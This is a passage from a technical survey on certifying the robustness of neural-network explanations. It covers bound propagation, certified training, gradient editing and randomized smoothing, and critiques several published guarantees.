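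The choice of which unit to split matters because $k$ undecided units can produce up to $2^k$ cases. Shi and colleagues estimate the benefit of a split by multiplying the area between the two lines that bound $sg$, which is $(U-L)^2/2$, by the weight of $sg$ in the final bound. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) also treats this choice as the key to scaling branch-and-bound when verifying outputs. But *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes complete verification by splitting as infeasible for larger networks because they have too many undecided units.

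Mixed-integer programming can find the exact answer. It represents each undecided unit with a 0-or-1 variable, writes the rest of the calculation as linear constraints, and uses a solver to search the combinations. LipMIP, which Jordan and Dimakis introduced in 2020, does this for Lipschitz constants. LipBaB combines interval bounds with splitting and can also reach the exact answer given enough time.

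The table gives the Lipschitz bounds that Shi and colleagues obtained, with running times in seconds. Smaller bounds are better. The results for images are averages over 100 test images.

| Network | LipMIP | LipBaB | RecurJac | Linear limits | Linear limits with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 4 layers, width 32 | 12.32 (382) | 13.74 (60) | 13.95 (24) | 13.24 (9) | 12.36 (16) |
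| Synthetic data, 8 layers, width 32 | 18,938 (1,000, stopped) | 964 (61) | 195 (42) | 35.6 (22) | 30.3 (60) |
| MNIST digits, 3 layers, width 20 | 14,219 (121, stopped) | 948 (63) | 1,091 (0.2) | 688 (5) | 397 (52) |
| MNIST digits, 2 convolutional layers | No result | No result | 12,515 (115) | 5,473 (8) | 5,459 (60) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4 convolutional layers | Too large | Too large | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 (30) | Not run |

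On the four-layer synthetic network, linear limits with splitting came within 0.4% of the exact answer in about a twenty-fourth of the time the exact computation took. On the eight-layer network, LipMIP had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its best bound by then was far worse than those from the other methods. On the convolutional MNIST network, which has about 9,000 hidden units, a minute of splitting improved the bound by only 0.3%.

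Linear limits were not always tighter than RecurJac. On a two-layer synthetic network, they gave a bound of 16.00 without splitting, while RecurJac gave 15.45 and the exact value was 15.42. The bounds can also loosen as the box grows. On a three-layer network of width 64, all the local methods gave the exact value of 15.49 when each feature could move by 0.01. At 0.2, the linear limits without splitting gave 40.3, which is worse than the 33.0 obtained by multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices, a crude bound that does not depend on the box.

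The CIFAR-10 network has four convolutional layers of 32 filters and a hidden layer of 256 units, for a total of about 94,000 hidden units and 4.7 million parameters. Linear limits gave a bound twelve times smaller than RecurJac's, but it is still too large to be useful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Lipschitz constant of about a million would allow the score to change by over 4,000 when every pixel moves by 1/255. No exact value is available, so the bound may be much larger than the true constant.

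Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still hard to scale to networks with tens of convolutional layers on ImageNet. They also keep the weights fixed, and they do not test the plain interval method that Wicker and colleagues published the same year. LipBaB is the closest comparison, but it bounds the norm and adds splitting.

### Verifiers that also track the slope

For an undecided unit, Shi and colleagues use a constant range for the slope, which ignores how the slope depends on the input. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the slope by linear functions. The method draws on the interval backward pass of Wicker and colleagues and gives bounds on the gradient that are linear in the input.

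This requires linear limits on the product of two varying quantities $a$ and $b$. If their lower limits are $a_L$ and $b_L$, then $(a - a_L)(b - b_L)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

$$ab \;\ge\; a_L\,b + b_L\,a - a_L b_L.$$

This is one of the McCormick inequalities. The others use the upper limits in the same way.

Vertovec and colleagues verified control barrier functions, which certify that a controlled system such as a robot can stay within a safe region. The conditions these functions must meet depend on the gradient of a network. On two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while an exact logical solver took 635 and 1,820 seconds. Their method also verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while the solver ran out of time.

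These times depend on dividing the input space into small regions. One network with only two layers of 64 units needed three million regions and 36 minutes. Dividing the space this way is practical for a control system with a few variables, but for a 784-pixel image, halving the range of every pixel once would produce $2^{784}$ regions.

### A bound from singular values

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, avoid propagating ranges through the network. They start from the derivative of the explanation at the original input. For a plain gradient explanation $g$, this is the Hessian $H$. They assume that $g$ is linear near the input, which makes the first-order approximation $H\delta$ that Ghorbani and colleagues used exact. The largest singular value of $H$, written $\xi_{\max}$, is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector,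 so

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon \qquad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

If each feature can change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently, the exact maximum is hard to compute even under the linear assumption, so Wang and Kong use the upper bound $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}|P_{ij}|}$, where $P = HH^\top$.

A limit $T$ on the length of the change also limits the angle between the two explanations. The sine of that angle is at most $T/\|g(x)\|_2$. For example, if the change is at most half as long as the original explanation, the angle is at most 30 degrees.

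Requiring the label to stay the same doesn't lower the bound for input changes of limited length. Under the linear approximation, the worst changes are two opposite vectors, and a flat boundary with one other class can rule out at most one of them.

The result is a guarantee only if the explanation is linear throughout the region, and Wang and Kong do not prove this for the networks they test. The approximation can fail badly for a ReLU network. The example network's Hessian at (1, 0.5) is zero, so the formula gives zero change at any distance, but the gradient becomes (1, 1) once the input crosses the kink.

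Wang and Kong replace the ReLU with a softplus to avoid zero second derivatives, but a sharp softplus still has second derivatives close to zero away from the origin. When the input to a softplus unit with $\beta = 10$ falls from 0.5 to −0.1, the unit's slope falls from 0.99 to 0.27, a change of 0.72. Extrapolating from the second derivative at 0.5 gives a change of only 0.04.

In tests that limited the length of the input change, up to 6.2% of attacked explanations exceeded the formula's bound on the two small greyscale datasets, and up to 0.42% did on CIFAR-10. Wang and Kong then multiply the bound by a correction factor. They find this factor by moving the input along the direction that $H$ stretches most and comparing the actual change in the explanation with the predicted one. No attacked explanation exceeded the corrected bound. Their experiments included over ten million attacks in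 total.

The corrected bound is still an estimate, because a guarantee needs an upper limit on the error of the linear approximation in every allowed direction. The correction measures the change in only one direction and gives a lower limit on the error there. On CIFAR-10 the error was 0.07 to 0.09, which Wang and Kong describe as negligible because the average length of an explanation was 3.47. It is more relevant to compare the error with the change they want to bound, which averaged 0.20 to 0.41 in their CIFAR-10 attacks on separate pixels.

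An upper limit on how fast the Hessian itself can change would close this gap. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, compute such a limit, $L_H$, layer by layer for smooth networks. They use it to bound outputs, but it also gives a sound bound on the gradient:

$$\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}L_H\,\varepsilon^2.$$

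For the softplus unit above, $L_H$ is about 9.6, and the bound on the change in slope for a move of 0.6 is 1.77. This bound is sound but useless, because a softplus slope cannot change by more than 1. For a move of 0.1, the bound is 0.055, and the true change is 0.011.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested their bounds on a drone controller with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. At the looser of two tolerances, branch-and-bound took 109 seconds with their bounds and 320 seconds with a method that uses only the gradient and a limit on the Hessian. At the tighter tolerance, the times were much closer, at 531 and 555 seconds. Wang and Kong had to give up the guarantee to apply their formula to ImageNet networks.

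### Claims to be first

Wicker and colleagues claim to be the first to certify explanations for general neural networks against changes to both the input and the parameters. Several earlier methods could already bound how far an explanation can change when only the input changes, although they were mostly developed for other purposes. RecurJac, from 2019, bounds the entries of the Jacobian, and therefore the entries of a gradient explanation. The same year, Lee and colleagues computed the distance to the nearest kink, which certifies that the gradient will not change at all within that distance.

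Entesari and Fazlyab credit Singla and Feizi (2020) with the first bounds on the Hessian of smooth networks. If the Hessian's norm is bounded throughout a region, the gradient can change by at most that bound times the distance moved. Smoothing certificates, which give guarantees for explanations averaged over noisy inputs, also predate the work of Wicker and colleagues.

Earlier work had already provided upper limits on differences between explanations, although Wang and Kong (2023) likewise describe their bound as the first attempt to do so. Their bound is guaranteed only under the linear assumption, but its definition does require the label to stay the same.

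Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* as a step towards such certificates. They certify the top pixels of class activation maps, which weight a late layer's activations to show where the evidence for a class lies. On traffic signs, the smallest input changes with which attacks succeeded were four to five times larger than the largest changes the method could certify against. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* lists a 2022 bound on the stability of the highest-ranked features.

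The claim by Wicker and colleagues therefore holds only in a narrower form. They added certificates for explanations when the parameters can vary within a box, and a way to let the inputs vary within a box at the same time.

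## Training networks whose explanations can be certified

Tighter bounds cannot certify a fragile explanation, and on large networks they are often too loose to certify even a robust one. Wicker and colleagues instead train the network itself to have narrow certified explanation widths. On medical images, only the networks they trained this way received useful certificates. This training often lowers accuracy, and it can narrow the widths partly by shrinking the whole gradient.

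### Adding the widths to the loss

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss. Gradient certification training adds a penalty to that loss:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f^{\theta}(x)\big) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i^{\text{cert}}(x, \theta, \varepsilon_t, \gamma_t).$$

The interval passes compute the certified widths $\delta_i^{\text{cert}}$. During training, the input and parameter boxes have sizes $\varepsilon_t$ and $\gamma_t$, and $\alpha$ weights the penalty. The passes consist of simple arithmetic, so standard software can differentiate the penalty with respect to each parameter.

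If only the input can change and every width is zero, the lower and upper limits on each entry of the gradient are equal, so the gradient $v$ is constant throughout the box. Moving from $x$ to any input $x'$ in the box then changes the score by exactly $v \cdot (x' - x)$, so the network is linear there. Wicker and colleagues illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points, which no straight line can separate. As they enlarge the training box, the boundary between the classes straightens, until the classifier is linear everywhere.

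A variant of the earlier two-unit network shows how the penalty works:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

With $a = 1$ this is the original network, whose widths at (1, 0.5) and $\varepsilon = 0.3$ are both 1. In general, each width is $|a|$, so the penalty is $2|a|$. Halving $a$ from 1 halves the penalty and changes the gradient at (1, 0.5) from (2, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). Moving the kink further away does not reduce the penalty until the kink leaves the box, because an undecided unit's slope can be anything from 0 to 1 wherever in the box the kink lies. For the score of a ReLU network, the penalty therefore works mainly by weakening the units that might switch.

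If the explanation concerns the cross-entropy loss instead of a score, the widths are positive even in a linear model, unless every weight is zero. This is because the gradient of the loss varies with the predicted probabilities, which change across the box.

### The penalty for parameter changes

For a linear score $w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ at every input. If each weight can grow or shrink by a proportion $\gamma$, the width for feature $i$ is $2\gamma|w_i|$, and the penalty is

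$$\sum_i \delta_i = 2\gamma \sum_i |w_i|.$$

For example, with weights of 3 and −1 and $\gamma = 0.01$, the widths are 0.06 and 0.02, and the penalty is their sum, 0.08. Statisticians call this sum the lasso penalty, which shrinks all the weights and sets the least useful ones to exactly zero. The penalty is zero only when every weight is zero, in which case the model ignores its input and the explanation is blank.

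Wicker and colleagues say that the parameter penalty, like the input penalty, encourages linear behaviour. It does straighten the boundary in their pictures of the crescents, but under the formula a linear model still incurs a penalty in proportion to its weights. The penalty favours smaller weights even more strongly in deeper networks. In the two-unit network with $a = 1$, changes of up to 10% in every weight give a total width of 1.6. Halving every weight in both layers reduces this to 0.4.

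The ordinary loss discourages shrinking the weights too far, because a network with tiny weights cannot classify anything confidently. The final network is a compromise, and its certified widths can be small because the explanation is steadier, the bounds are tighter, or the gradient is smaller. A smaller gradient alone does not make the ranking of features more stable.

### Results on six datasets

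Wicker and colleagues tested two financial datasets and four sets of small images.

| Dataset | Input | Network | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult and German Credit | Personal and financial details | Two fully connected layers of 256 units | None |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 784 pixels | One fully connected and one convolutional | About 2 points per 0.01 of $\varepsilon_t$ |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Grey chest X-rays, 784 pixels | Convolutional | 3% |
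| DermaMNIST | Colour images of skin, 2,352 values | Convolutional | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | Colour images of blood cells, 2,352 values | Convolutional | 20% |

The Adult task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the German Credit task is to predict whether they are a good credit risk. The attacker is a customer who slightly alters their details so that the model appears to rely on gender. An attack succeeds if gender becomes one of the five features with the largest gradients. Attacks often succeeded on Adult against ordinary networks and against networks trained to have small gradients, while the German Credit networks were harder to fool. On both datasets, only gradient certification training produced certificates. The paper's text does not state how large $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ were, so we can't easily judge how demanding these certificates are. But an attack's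 success depends on how the features rank, so shrinking all the gradients uniformly would not have prevented it.

For MNIST, the attacker tries to make the explanation highlight a 5 × 5 patch near a corner of the image. Wicker and colleagues used 20 such targets and set the threshold for the mean squared error at $\tau = 0.04$ after looking at examples. They could certify the fully connected network even at $\varepsilon = 1$, which lets every pixel take any value from black to white. This means that no image could produce any of the target explanations.

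The threshold makes this result hard to interpret. A target has 25 pixels at 1 and 759 at 0, so a blank map has an error of 25/784, or 0.032. Unless Wicker and colleagues rescaled the gradients first, which they do not mention, a blank map would count as a successful attack.

Their test for untargeted attacks can miss a reversed explanation. It divides the length of the farthest gradient in the reachable set by the length of the original gradient, and counts an attack as possible if the ratio exceeds 2. If the original gradient is (1, 0) and the farthest is (−1, 0), the explanation has reversed, but the ratio is only 1. The figure's caption describes another measure, the average width divided by the size of the gradient, which would detect the reversal.

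The MNIST networks also had more certifiable predictions. Smaller gradients and tighter bounds are more likely causes than a constant gradient, because a linear function can still cross the boundary between two classes within the box if it is steep.

The convolutional network for the medical images has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a hidden layer of 100 units. Wicker and colleagues trained it with $\varepsilon_t = \gamma_t = 0.01$, and tested it on PneumoniaMNIST and DermaMNIST with changes of up to 0.025 per pixel value or 2.5% per weight. They used the same corner targets as for MNIST. On PneumoniaMNIST, the ordinary network resisted most attacks, but they could not certify its explanations. On BloodMNIST, the share of test images with certified explanations under input changes rose from 0% to 73%. Accuracy on BloodMNIST fell by 20%, but they think better settings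 could reduce this loss.

### Why certification costs accuracy

Wicker and colleagues also measured the average width per pixel on 100 PneumoniaMNIST images. It was 10.199 after ordinary training and 0.026 after training for certified predictions, a method that makes it easier to prove that a prediction will not change. They report that their method reduced the width by about another two orders of magnitude, to roughly 0.0003, but give no exact figure. They did not divide these widths by the size of the gradient, so the figures don't show how much of the reduction came from smaller gradients.

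Some of the reduction may also come from tighter bounds rather than a more stable explanation. For the three-unit network from earlier, the penalty is 4, although the explanation is the same everywhere in the box. Training can reduce this penalty only by changing the network so that interval arithmetic gives tighter bounds on the explanation.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied how much this requirement restricts a network. They analysed predictions, and began with networks that have linear layers and no activations. If such a network has weight matrices $W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(L)}$, the exact radius of the output box and the radius that interval propagation gives are

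$$\left|W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}\right|\varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad |W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(1)}|\,\varepsilon.$$

Contributions of opposite sign can cancel only in the exact radius, so the two agree only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. In a two-layer network with $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights, only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ input–output signs can then be chosen independently (19 of 100 when $d = 10$).

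Mao and colleagues conclude that interval training strongly restricts the network, which explains much of the lost accuracy. At the start of training, the bounds loosen with depth and also, though only polynomially, with layer width. Training then tightens them. The backward pass multiplies by the same weight matrices, so certifying explanations probably restricts a network similarly.

### Detecting bias in a model

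Wicker and colleagues also tested whether their training makes a biased model easier to recognise. They chose a proportion $p$ of people in the majority group and gave them all positive labels, then gave negative labels to the same proportion of the minority group. A model trained on these labels learns to discriminate. They measured how strongly its explanation reveals this by the sensitive feature's share of the gradient:

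$$\frac{|v_j|}{\sum_i |v_i|}.$$

The sensitive feature had a much larger share after gradient certification training than after other kinds of training. One check that the altered labels had created bias was the difference between the model's outputs for people who differed only in the sensitive feature. This difference grew with $p$ on both financial datasets. A second measure, which compares whole groups, also rose on Adult, but the trend was less clear on German Credit.

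Wicker and colleagues suggest that local linearity makes the explanations better calibrated, but the penalty may have changed what the models rely on. Suppose a linear model has a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.3 on each of six other features, so gender has 33% of the total weight. If the features are independent and on the same scale, a lasso penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Subtracting 0.2 leaves gender with 0.7 and the others with 0.1 each, which raises gender's share to 54% even though the model relies on gender less than before.

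The study therefore shows that these models' explanations point more clearly to a bias deliberately added to the labels. It doesn't show that they describe the bias more accurately. Testing that would require comparing each share with how much that model's decisions depend on the feature. Wicker and colleagues say the method should supplement a thorough fairness evaluation, not replace it.

### Penalising curvature and searching for attacks

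Earlier training defences aim for steadier explanations without computing a certificate. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues penalise the norm of the Hessian $H$, which limits how fast the explanation can change. Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimate its norm by multiplying it by a random vector $u$. The average squared length of $Hu$ equals the sum of the squares of $H$'s entries, and each sample needs only two backward passes.

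The penalty reduces curvature at the training images, but a guarantee would need a limit on curvature at every input an attacker could reach. The penalty works only with smooth activations, so Dombrowski and colleagues combined it with softplus units and with weight decay, which keeps the weights small. They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 photographs by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, which is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack. Together, the three measures raised the correlation between the original and the new gradient map from 0.32 to 0.73, and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients. Accuracy fell when any of the three was too strong.

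Attribution adversarial training, which Jiefeng Chen and others proposed in 2019, searches for an attack at every training step. In the version for plain gradients that Wicker and colleagues tested, the penalty is

$$\alpha \max_{x' \in T} \left\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\right\|_1.$$

A ten-step search estimates the maximum over the input box $T$ but may underestimate it. The certified widths may instead be too high. For the three-unit network, the search's estimate is zero, which is correct.

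Wicker and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST with changes of up to 0.0125 per pixel. They chose this small limit so that the other methods would have some success. All of the methods helped against attacks. A simpler method, which penalises the squared length of the gradient at a noisy copy of the image, gave the second-best certificates. Because it penalises only the gradient's size, this result is further evidence that smaller gradients account for some of the certified robustness.

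### Protecting the ranking of features

In 2024, Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, introduced R2ET, which aims to keep the same $k$ features at the top of the ranking. With the features numbered from most to least important, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} \;-\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\,\sum_{j > k} (v_i - v_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \|H\|.$$

The second term rewards a large gap between the top features and the rest, and the third discourages curvature. Unlike the penalty on certified widths, this loss does not favour a blank map, because a blank map has no gaps. The loss adds two backward passes to each training step, while adversarial training may need 40 steps of search.

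Chen and colleagues prove that the order of two features cannot change within a certain distance of the input. That distance is the gap between the features divided by the largest difference between their rows of the Hessian at nearby points. If the gap is 0.3 and the largest difference is 6, the order is safe within a distance of 0.05. R2ET does not compute the largest difference during training, so it does not produce a certificate for any particular input.

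The table gives the percentage of top features that stayed at the top under an attack meant to change the ranking. "Top" means the top 8 features for Adult and COMPAS, and the top 50 for the other datasets. COMPAS is a dataset on reoffending, and ADHD is a dataset of brain networks.

| Training | Adult | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
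| Adversarial, on the ranking | 68.4 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| Softplus units | 97.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Hessian penalty only | 87.1 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Gap term only | 97.5 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
| R2ET with both terms | 92.1 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

Which of the two terms helps more depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the improvement came from the Hessian penalty, while on Adult the gap term alone worked best. On ADHD, combining the terms was clearly better than using either one. On COMPAS, softplus units, which are simpler than any of the penalties, gave the best result.

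Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that maximise the mean squared error, the measure that Wicker and colleagues mainly use. On the ADHD dataset, 81.1% of the ordinary network's top features remained at the top after such an attack, compared with 45.5% after an attack on the ranking. Resistance to attacks on mean squared error can therefore give a false impression of how stable the top features are.

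### Adversarial training for predictions

Adversarial training usually protects predictions. At each step it finds altered inputs that raise the loss and trains the network to classify them correctly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, report that adversarial training makes saliency maps steadier under random noise but can make them less stable relative to the output. To measure stability relative to the output, they use a metric from Agarwal and colleagues that divides the change in the explanation by the change in the class scores, for altered inputs that keep their predicted class. Lower values are better. With adversarial training, the value for the plain gradient rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on images of clothing, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

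Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the explanations change noticeably even when the prediction does not. The ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the scores cannot establish this alone, because adversarial training also makes the scores change less, so the ratio can rise even when the explanation becomes steadier. For example, if the change in the explanation falls from 10% to 8% and the change in the scores falls from 1 to 0.5, the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.16. The result does show that the explanations stabilized proportionally less than the scores did. In their noise test, which also kept only inputs whose prediction stayed the same, the explanations became more stable.

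To improve the ratio, Bhusal and colleagues blur the network's internal feature maps after its first block of layers. Blurring reversed about two thirds of the deterioration on the clothing images and four fifths on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training alone lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Adding blurring lowered accuracy on ImageNette further, to 66.6%.

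### Editing a finished network

All these penalties are soft, so training can still produce a wide or unstable explanation if that improves the predictions enough. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) introduced ProGrad, which changes a trained network's parameters as little as possible to make its gradients meet exact requirements at chosen inputs.

ProGrad changes only the biases and the weights of one layer, and it requires every unit to stay on or off as before. The gradient and the conditions that keep each unit on or off are then linear in the parameters that can change, so a standard linear programming solver can find the smallest suitable change. If the solver finds none, a suitable network with a different pattern of active units may still exist.

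Suppose we want the gradient of the original two-unit network at (1, 0.5) to be (2, 0.4) instead of (2, 0). The second entry is the sum of the weights that the two units put on $x_2$, which are 1 and −1. Raising both by 0.2 gives 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The units now receive 1.6 and 0.6, so both stay on and the gradient is (2, 0.4).

Tao and Thakur applied ProGrad to ResNet152, a large image classifier. They took noisy images that the network misclassified and required the Grad-CAM map for each one to match the map for the clean version of that image. With 100 images, ProGrad met every requirement in 22 minutes, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 78.31% to 78.08%. Conventional fine-tuning met less than 7% of the requirements. With 1,000 images and a looser tolerance, ProGrad took almost four hours, and accuracy was 77.43%. ProGrad also made two small language models reproduce the integrated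 gradients of larger models on up to 200 sentences.

These networks are far larger than any that Wicker and colleagues certified, but the guarantee covers only the listed inputs. It doesn't constrain the explanation of an image that differs from a listed one by a single pixel. Tao and Thakur also acknowledge that someone could use ProGrad to tamper with explanations. A developer could choose the explanations for the cases an auditor will examine, with almost no loss of accuracy.

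### The limits of interval training in 2026

Research on certified predictions suggests how far interval training can scale. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned the leading methods automatically and compared them across the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. These are some of the best results for MTL-IBP, a leading method that trains on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds.

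| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.7% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 39.8% | 30.7% |

Kaulen and colleagues found that progress has stalled at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where plain interval training from 2018 is still competitive. Wicker and colleagues used a limit of 0.025 for medical images, which is about 6/255 and close to this difficult range. An explanation certificate uses the same forward bounds and then adds the error of the backward pass, so it is probably harder to obtain on the same network. Tiny ImageNet images are 64 × 64 pixels, much smaller than the photographs in most attacks on explanations.

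Training has made more progress on smaller input changes, where the best methods do not train on sound bounds for the full box. SABR, for example, uses an attack to find an input and propagates a small box around it. A separate, more precise verifier then provides the proof. Gradient certification could also separate training from proof, with linear bounds in the final check.

Better tuning could also reduce the loss of accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues improved the ordinary accuracy of one older method by nearly six points on CIFAR-10. But they chose settings using the test images, as is usual in the field, and the results were worse when they used separate images. Wicker and colleagues report only one setting for each medical dataset, so we don't know how much accuracy a network must lose for its explanations of blood cell images to be certified.

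## Statistical certificates for smoothed explanations

Statistical certificates do not depend on what happens inside the network, so they work on the large image classifiers that most attacks on explanations target, where interval certificates do not yet work. The method combines the explanations of many noisy copies of an input into one smoothed explanation. The guarantee holds for this smoothed explanation with a chosen high probability.

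### Turning vote shares into a radius

Randomized smoothing comes from research on predictions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applies it to any procedure that assigns a label to an input. The method makes copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of each copy, labels the noisy copies, and chooses the most common label. A label's vote share is the proportion of noisy copies that receive it.

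Suppose a label has a vote share of $p$, and someone changes the input by $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves too, so the share may fall, but it cannot fall below

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $t$, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the length of the change. Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the worst possible labelling procedure, whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the change. The label keeps its majority as long as this limit is above one half, which gives the certified radius

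$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The earlier network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ shows how this works for an explanation. Its gradient changes from (2, 0) to (1, 1) when its second unit switches off. At (1, 0.5) with $\sigma = 0.3$, the second unit is on in 88% of noisy copies, so the radius is 0.3 × 1.18 = 0.35. This equals the distance to the line where the unit switches, because the boundary is flat, as in the worst case.

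For a large network, nobody can calculate the vote share exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 new ones to estimate a lower limit on its share. They limited the chance of a false certificate to 0.1%. Certifying one ImageNet prediction took 110 seconds.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy receives the same label, the certified radius at this confidence is at most $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000.

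### Keeping the top features

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, applied smoothing to saliency maps. They certify how many of the top $K$ pixels will still be in the top $K$ after any change of length up to $\rho$. If $h_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest value in the smoothed map, and all values lie between 0 and 1, at least $i$ of the top pixels stay when

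$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge h_{[2K-i]}.$$

The factor of 2 accounts for one pixel's value falling while another's rises. To certify that at least 80 of the top 100 pixels stay there, for example, one compares the 80th pixel with the 120th. If fewer than 80 stayed, at least 21 others would have entered the top 100, including one that originally ranked below 120th. But the condition guarantees that the first 80 pixels all stay above that one, so they would also be in the top 100, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than 80 stayed.

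Estimating the map from a limited number of noisy copies of the image widens the required gap. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of such copies, and Smilkov and colleagues recommended using 50. With that number, each value for an ImageNet image has an error margin of 0.395. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the margin to 0.031.

Even then, the bounds for SmoothGrad were too weak to be useful. Levine and colleagues therefore set the highest-ranked pixels in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A pixel's smoothed value is then the proportion of noisy maps in which it is among the highest-ranked. If this value is 0.9, with $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.03$, no pixel with a value of 0.76 or less can overtake it, even after allowing for the error margin. This version gave useful certificates for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet.

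Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, tried to extend the guarantee to attacks that can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. They use a measure from privacy research that describes how hard it is to tell which of two inputs produced a noisy output. If the noisy copies of the original and altered images are hard to tell apart, their average explanations should be similar. For changes of up to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 per pixel, they report guaranteed overlaps of 67%, 51% and 27%, and measured overlaps under attack of 67%, 66% and 63%.

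However, the published proof for these attacks has a gap. It applies a result about how well noise hides a change in one pixel to changes in every pixel at once. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 can hide a change of 0.03 in one pixel, but the evidence from thousands of such changes adds up, so the guaranteed overlaps do not follow from the proof. The measured overlaps cannot establish the guarantee either, because Liu and colleagues designed the attack against the plain gradient, not the smoothed map. The privacy calculation is valid for Gaussian noise when the total length of the change is limited.

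### Bounding the angle

In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong bound the cosine similarity between two smoothed explanations. They average explanations over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the input. If the input moves by less than $2r$, the old and new balls overlap, and the shared region contributes equally to both averages. The average explanation $h$ can therefore shift by at most

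$$A = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S},$$

where $M$ is the greatest possible length of a single explanation, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ is the total volume that lies in only one of the two balls. From this they conclude that the cosine similarity is at least

$$\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + A^2}}.$$

This formula is wrong because it treats a shift perpendicular to $h$ as the worst case. A shift that also points partly opposite to $h$ can turn the explanation further. Suppose $M = 1$ and 30% of each ball lies outside the other, so $A = 0.6$. The smoothed explanation can then move from (0.3, 0.4) to (−0.3, 0.4), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.28, below the formula's guarantee of 0.64.

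The correct bound is $\sqrt{1 - A^2/\|h\|^2}$ if $A$ is smaller than the length of $h$. If $A$ is larger, this argument gives no useful guarantee. The bounds Wang and Kong report for ImageNet range from 0.17 to 0.30, and their highest bound for MNIST is 0.64. All of these values correspond to a possible shift longer than the explanation, so correcting the formula would leave no guarantee for any of them. None of the 200,000 MNIST images they attacked in each setting violated the printed bound, but this does not prove that the bound is correct.

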